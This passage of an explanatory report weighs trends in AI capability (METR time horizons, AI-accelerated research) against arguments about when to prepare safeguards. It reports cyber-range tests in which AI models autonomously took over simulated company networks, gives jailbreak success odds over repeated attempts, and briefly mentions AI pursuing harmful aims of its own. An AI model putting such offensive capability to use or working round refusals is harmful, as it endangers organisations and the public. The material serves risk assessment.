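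*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) repeated METR's analysis, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that lengthens every task by the same proportion moves all the horizons together, so it doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that would change it. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the measured times for those tasks are too short, and the true trend is steeper than the measured one.

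Saturation is a more immediate problem. Once a system solves nearly every task in the collection, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than most of the tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, more growth than the trend produces in a year. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in the November update, but people's times for these are estimates, and they acknowledge in the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

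### Which curve to extend

METR uses an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing.

A few years of data can't settle the choice, however. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon grows about 1,000-fold in 40 months, from a working week to some twenty years of work. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, it grows about 150-fold, to three years of work. If each takes 10% less time, the doublings add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at that date, meaning that no task is too long. Yet the next three doublings would take 13.2 months in the slowing case, 12 in the steady case and 10.8 in the accelerating one, and METR's intervals are too wide for anyone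 to tell these apart in a year's time.

### Equal multiples that are not equally hard

Calling growth exponential also assumes that each doubling of task length is a similar increase in difficulty for an AI system. In METR's formula, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and fitted it to the same 228 tasks. Their curve predicted success on held-out tasks better on all twelve scores they calculated.

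The curve is nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, which is why GPT-4-era systems crossed that range so easily. Some of the corrected horizons fall outside METR's published intervals.

The flat stretch does not explain why more recent growth has been so fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came after it, at 60 minutes on the revised tasks, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling every 113 days, although an estimate from two uncertain points is weak.

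Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's overall ability on the tasks, without converting it to minutes, and rescaled the result, it matched METR's chart almost exactly. The regular trend therefore seems to be in ability on this kind of task, and the conversion to hours is less certain. They see no reason why the straight-line relationship between human time and difficulty should continue for tasks longer than a day. If difficulty again barely rose with human time, horizons would increase rapidly with little gain in ability. If it rose steeply, horizons would stall while systems kept improving. Human time may be a poor predictor of difficulty in other kinds of work, as it was for questions about videos and in a study of a wide range of economically useful tasks.

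### Work that is hard to score

METR tests AI systems on tasks with clear instructions and automatic checks of the answer, which most jobs lack. It reports that the systems did worse on its messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test. It advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project.

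In the November 2026 update, METR tested judgement directly. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the results.

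These results suggest that a time horizon of one working week on software tasks overstates what a system can do when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. But they are a single observation, and a score of zero provides no rate of improvement to extrapolate. Forecasters can say that judgement is an obstacle today, but they have little basis for saying how long it will remain one.

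Naam based his factors of 33 and 41, the gaps between benchmarks and companies' internal work, on a post by OpenAI about AI in its own research and on the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also compared the internal figures with the best horizon he could reconstruct for 1 September 2026, 26.7 hours, and got factors of 133 and 177. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

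Critics replied that he had reconstructed the benchmark horizons from the wrong measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The objection has some merit. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double every seven weeks, much faster than in any trend METR has published, so the reconstruction may explain part of the gap.

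If 10% of requests inside a company cannot succeed, a system has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With GPT-5's value of β, that cuts the measured horizon by a factor of 2.3. If 15% are impossible, the factor is 5.5, and at 19% it is about 40, which would explain the whole gap. Small errors in the estimated share of impossible requests therefore greatly change the measured horizon at 80% success. A comparison at 50% would be much less sensitive.

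Critics also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam has little data to test this because Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and he criticises it for that.

For forecasting, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, real work would follow the same curve as the benchmark 20 months later. METR earlier found similar exponential trends at very different levels across fields, which supports the idea of a constant gap. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, the benchmark trend would predict useful work poorly, even after allowing for a delay. But five months is a short record, and people may give a better system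 harder requests, which would hold down its measured horizon.

### Compute and reinforcement learning

A trend in AI capability continues only as long as its causes do. Companies have trained each generation of AI on much more computing power than the last, but they cannot indefinitely increase spending faster than the economy grows, as Moore pointed out for the chip industry. Better algorithms also get more out of the same hardware.

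Much of the recent speed-up probably came from reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. It suits coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers immediately. This would explain why progress has been fastest on the kind of task METR can score automatically and slower on tests of judgement.

*metr time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of training compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold while raising the total by only 9%. If it uses half, the same increase requires 5.5 times the total. Once the share is large, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute. Moore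 made a similar forecast in 1975, when he noticed that chip designers had little wasted space left to eliminate. Growth in horizons had not clearly slowed by November 2026.

Forecasts based on causal arguments can also be too high. Greenblatt had found it fairly plausible that larger reinforcement-learning runs would produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours on the tasks METR used then. Simply extrapolating the seven-month trend gave about 1.7 hours, which was closer.

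### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems do a growing share of the research that improves them, the trend could steepen. The most detailed evidence that this has begun is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which relies on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, which Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives as March 2024 to October 2025. According to EconoTimes, METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

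Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even the researchers who saw it were unsure which was right.

Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same growth rate before and after, though Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence against this. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. A larger model can explain a jump without AI having helped with the research, so AI's contribution would be smaller if this interpretation is right.

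The time horizon METR measures rose from about five hours in November 2025 to about 40 hours a year later, doubling every four months. That is close to the rate between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, so METR's results do not show the pace doubling either. The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks in between and tests mainly public systems, while the acceleration at Anthropic is clearest in unreleased models.

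OpenAI's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has also improved faster in 2026. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this can be explained without AI speeding up the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and spare computing power all at once. A speedup from catching up like this would be temporary, as the rapid fall in sequencing costs was.

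If AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose half of past progress came from more computing power and half from better algorithms. Computing power is growing no faster than before, so algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If algorithms contributed two-thirds of past progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

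Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of their product, labour has to rise four- to ninefold for a two- to threefold speed-up. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that labour has to rise about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, though people are not always good judges of their own productivity.

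Controlled measurements are at an early stage. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent up to eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compares two AI systems rather than AI with unaided work, and it measures running time, a result that a computer can readily check.

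Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation assumes that the growth rate will keep rising, and measuring a change in the rate takes more data than measuring the rate itself. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted about a year, whereas the steep fall in sequencing costs lasted four years before it slowed.

Whether AI progress compounds depends on a loop with three steps, according to Davidson (2026) in *Updates from METR report*: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. On the second step, a twofold speed-up without any faster growth in computing power is evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments would stop progress almost at once, but it does not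 rule out a shortage later, when labour has grown much further ahead of the hardware. Davidson considers a runaway acceleration far from inevitable, but he expects that even without it, fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast.

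## What the two approaches imply for judging risk from advanced AI

People who disagree about the dangers of AI often agree about what today's systems can do. Whether they forecast future capabilities from present ones or from trends, they need further premises to reach a conclusion about risk.

### The two arguments

The case for waiting has three premises:

1. Today's AI systems cannot do the dangerous thing, such as breaking into a power company or guiding a novice through making a virus.
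2. They will remain unable to do it for a long time.
3. When they get close, people will notice and still have time to respond.

Serious concern is therefore premature. The case for preparing now has four premises:

1. Ability at the relevant tasks is growing at a measured rate.
2. It will keep growing until AI systems can do the dangerous thing.
3. Someone will then get hold of such a system, want to do harm with it, use it, and overcome the defences.
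4. Adequate safeguards take longer to build than this growth allows.

Preparation should therefore start now.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes a careful case for waiting. It concluded that the studies and models available at the time did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. It did not claim that this would remain true, and it recommended more rigorous testing as AI improved.

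Someone who accepts that AI is improving quickly can still favour waiting if the warning signs will be clear and safeguards can be built quickly. Slow progress is a poor reason to wait if safeguards take decades to build. Much of the dispute is therefore about warning signs and safeguards, which forecasts of AI's abilities don't cover.

Some people worry mainly about AI systems that pursue harmful aims of their own, which could happen without any human intending harm. Judging this risk requires knowing what aims training has given the system, and trends in ability do not measure those either.

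### Breaking into computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI systems on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026.

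| Reported | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts |
| Later in 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 |
| Later in 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

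The middle results come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and the last from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). More than one company's models made gains. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that an OpenAI model was the second to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks.

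In April the institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the models also built and repaired their own tools, something the institute had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

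A forecaster who had followed only complete takeovers of Zero Energy would have had no trend to extend, because OpenAI's previous model scored zero. Takeovers can go from never to always within one generation because an attacker must get every step right. If a model has the same independent chance of success at each of 32 steps, a 90% chance per step gives a complete takeover 3% of the time, and a 99% chance gives 72%. (Real attackers can retry a failed step, so this exaggerates the effect.)

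Measures that give credit for partial success provided more warning. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps without ever finishing, and Mythos Preview averaged 22. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tested the model with OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 graded hacking challenges (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved no takeovers, while GPT-6 Astra achieved a takeover in every completed run.

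The December result does not show that a model can break into a defended company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Someone arguing for waiting can therefore still name a missing ability, but it is different from the one missing in April, which a model demonstrated less than eight months later.

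### Helping novices make viruses

The case for waiting has better support in biology. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

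Most respondents in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the study reports that a follow-up test found models had already passed it. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. It answered only 43.8% of the questions correctly, but *AI and Biological Risk* notes that it beat 94% of expert virologists on questions chosen to suit their specialties.

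That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters off. To succeed, a participant had to complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three.

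The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on tasks done entirely at a computer.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. So few people finished that even ten successes with AI against five without it would not have been statistically significant. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raises success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with no help or with a doubling, and the models tested are now well over a year old.

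Forecasters had expected a much higher success rate. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the group with AI was 27%. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, with 16%. So experts in this field had underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test, then overestimated how much it would help in the lab. After seeing the result, forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, which is close to forecasting no change.

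The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. If passing the virology test multiplied the risk by five, forecasters surveyed after models had passed it should have put the risk at about 1.5%. The median of Parry and colleagues' 77 respondents was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of disaster, and fell to 0.2% after they learned the trial's result. The surveys had different respondents, and some of the later group may not have known about the test. But a threshold can also seem much less alarming after a model crosses it than it did beforehand, either because people have learned that it meant little or because nothing terrible has happened yet.

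### From ability to harm

A person who wants to misuse a capable model must first get access to it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a more than 99% chance with Sol. OpenAI also monitors risky accounts across conversations, so repeated attempts may be noticed. These protections don't help once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then run a copy without the company's filters.

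Intent has no growth curve to extrapolate. But it is not independent of ability, because an attack that costs $168 in computing is open to people who could never have hired a team of hackers.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the deployment of AI in safety-critical work lags far behind its invention. They restated this view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt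 open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

The history of genome sequencing supports their view that institutions slow the benefits of a new technology, but it is less clear that institutions slow harm to the same degree. A hospital needs approval to use a new system, but a criminal does not. Slow institutions can also make a society more vulnerable, because its defenders have to work through committees and budgets and replace old software. Kapoor and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central.

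Losses from crime measure harm more directly than any test of ability. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a May and June 2026 survey of its expert panel, cites FBI figures showing that reported cybercrime losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If losses kept growing at that rate, about 27% a year, they would reach roughly $87 billion in 2031. The median expert forecast $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, so even the forecast for rapid progress implies slower growth than in recent years. Many of the experts thought deepfakes and other deception would drive the losses, and a test of breaking into networks does not measure skill at deception.

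The panel also forecast larger harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. For a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' median forecasts were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
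|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates in the lower row assume nearly everything about AI's abilities that the case for preparing does, yet the median expert still sees a 90% chance of no such catastrophe this century. Most of the experts' doubt must therefore concern what happens after AI becomes capable. A 10% chance of losing a tenth of humanity is still an enormous risk. But these estimates are opinions that nobody can yet check against outcomes, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions did not show whose estimates of such risks to trust.

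### Will anyone notice in time?

The case for waiting depends on a recognisable warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that none will come. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students on their own reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% of the time when two actors beside them pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concludes that people hesitate because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but everyone who hears it knows that everyone else has heard it too. In his view, signs of approaching AGI will always be like smoke, and experts will keep arguing about them almost until the end.

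Yudkowsky adds that experts tend to judge how far off a technology is by how hard the work feels with today's tools. In 1939, three years before he oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI researchers who thought AGI was far away to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two of them answered.

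A reader of the essay replied that an unchanging forecast can be reasonable. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect 20 more rolls on average, even just before the 1 appears. Similarly, if a technology has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is about fifty years in every year until it arrives. But this gives little reason to wait, because a 2% chance each year amounts to an 18% chance within ten years.

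Yudkowsky's argument also counts against trend extrapolation. He thinks confident forecasts of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead, so his case for acting early requires only a real chance that dangerous AI will arrive soon, not a trend that reaches a dangerous level on a known date. But the argument would have supported much the same urgency in 1960 as in 2017, and it gives little help in deciding how much to spend. Another reader objected that nobody has an alarm for alien invasion, because nobody has seen a spaceship. A measured trend is useful here because it gives some evidence of what is coming and how soon.

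The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", advances that would show human-level AI was getting close. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, replied that this works only if the canaries come well before AGI.

Events in 2026 partly bear Yudkowsky out. The Zero Energy result surprised the people who built the test, yet its caveats leave plenty to argue about. Governments have nevertheless acted on less than certainty. The expert panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. (It did not count for the forecast, because the models were already out.)

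People can also agree on an alarm in advance. A reader pointed out that fire alarms work partly because schools drill children to obey them. OpenAI has a capability threshold that serves as such an alarm, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model. It responded by releasing the model with stronger safeguards, so the value of an agreed alarm depends on the action attached to it. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute, warning that people who wait for certainty will act "too late to help much, in the best case".

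### How early the trigger must come

Yudkowsky says that anyone who plans to respond later should have a timetable. Suppose a measure of ability doubles every *d* months, the danger begins at level *D*, and safeguards take *L* months to put in place once work starts. For the safeguards to be ready in time, work must start when the measure reaches

trigger = D × 2^(−L/d).

The table gives the trigger as a fraction of the danger level for two rates of growth in METR's task time horizon. The horizon doubles about every four months at the recent rate and about every eight months at half that rate.

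| Time safeguards take | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/2.8 | 1/1.7 |
| 12 months | 1/8 | 1/2.8 |
| 24 months | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| 36 months | 1/512 | 1/23 |

If the trend is half as fast, the trigger as a fraction of the danger level becomes the square root of what it was, so the trend's speed matters most when safeguards take a long time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the danger begins when AI can do tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, and that safeguards take two years. With the faster trend, the trigger is 2,000/64, or about 31 hours. The best systems are already at about 40 hours, so work should have started some six weeks ago. With the slower trend, the trigger is 2,000/8, or 250 hours, and work doesn't need to start for another 21 months. Two people who agree about today's systems and the danger level can therefore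 disagree about whether to start work this year.

At the faster rate, a system is already at the trigger when it can do only a sixty-fourth of the dangerous task. Anyone who inspected it then would correctly conclude that it was nowhere near dangerous. Waiting can therefore be a mistake even when those who recommend it are right about the system's present ability.

Allowing for measurement error lowers the trigger further. METR's upper estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central one, so guarding against an error that large divides the trigger by another 5.5. If a developer's unreleased model is six months ahead of the one outsiders test, the faster trend divides it by a further 2.8. The institute also needed five months to build the Zero Energy test, and hacking ability would grow 2.4-fold in that time if it too doubled every four months.

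The formula is useless if nobody knows where the danger begins, and people can misjudge that badly, as examples from biology show. It also works only if growth continues. If the measure levels off below the danger level, as aircraft speed levelled off below what planners expected, early work will have been unnecessary.

### Too early or too late

A planner unsure of the growth rate has to weigh the risk of acting too late against the risk of acting too early. Suppose safeguards take two years and doubling times of four, six and eight months seem equally likely. Setting the trigger for the middle case, at a sixteenth of the danger level, makes the safeguards eight months late if the trend is fast and eight months early if it is slow. If being a month late is as bad as being a month early, this trigger minimizes the expected harm. If being late is nine times as bad, the best trigger is a sixty-fourth,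 which is early enough even for the fastest of the three trends.

The biosecurity survey allows a rough comparison between introducing safeguards too late and too early. Experts considered a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies blocked attempts to evade their safeguards and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the difference is 850 expected deaths a year. Introducing these measures two years late would therefore lead to about 1,700 more expected deaths, if that scenario came true and the experts were right. Introducing them two years early would cost some money and cause some inconvenience, but the screening would still catch some people who had no help from AI.

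Other precautions have much greater downsides. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but warn that preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks progress. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If a precaution delays a treatment or a safer car, people die from the delay as well. Early action can also target the wrong thing, as IBM's spending on X-ray lithography did. Officials who raise several false alarms will find it harder to get people to listen to their next warning.

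How early to act therefore depends on the precaution. A company can withhold a model within days, so it can wait to take that costly step until a model is close to dangerous, provided that it tests the model before release. Replacing insecure software across an economy or passing a law on DNA orders takes years, so at current rates of progress that work has to start while models are still far below any level that looks dangerous. After its April test, the AI Security Institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. These measures spread slowly, but they also stop human hackers, so an organisation loses very little by adopting them too early.
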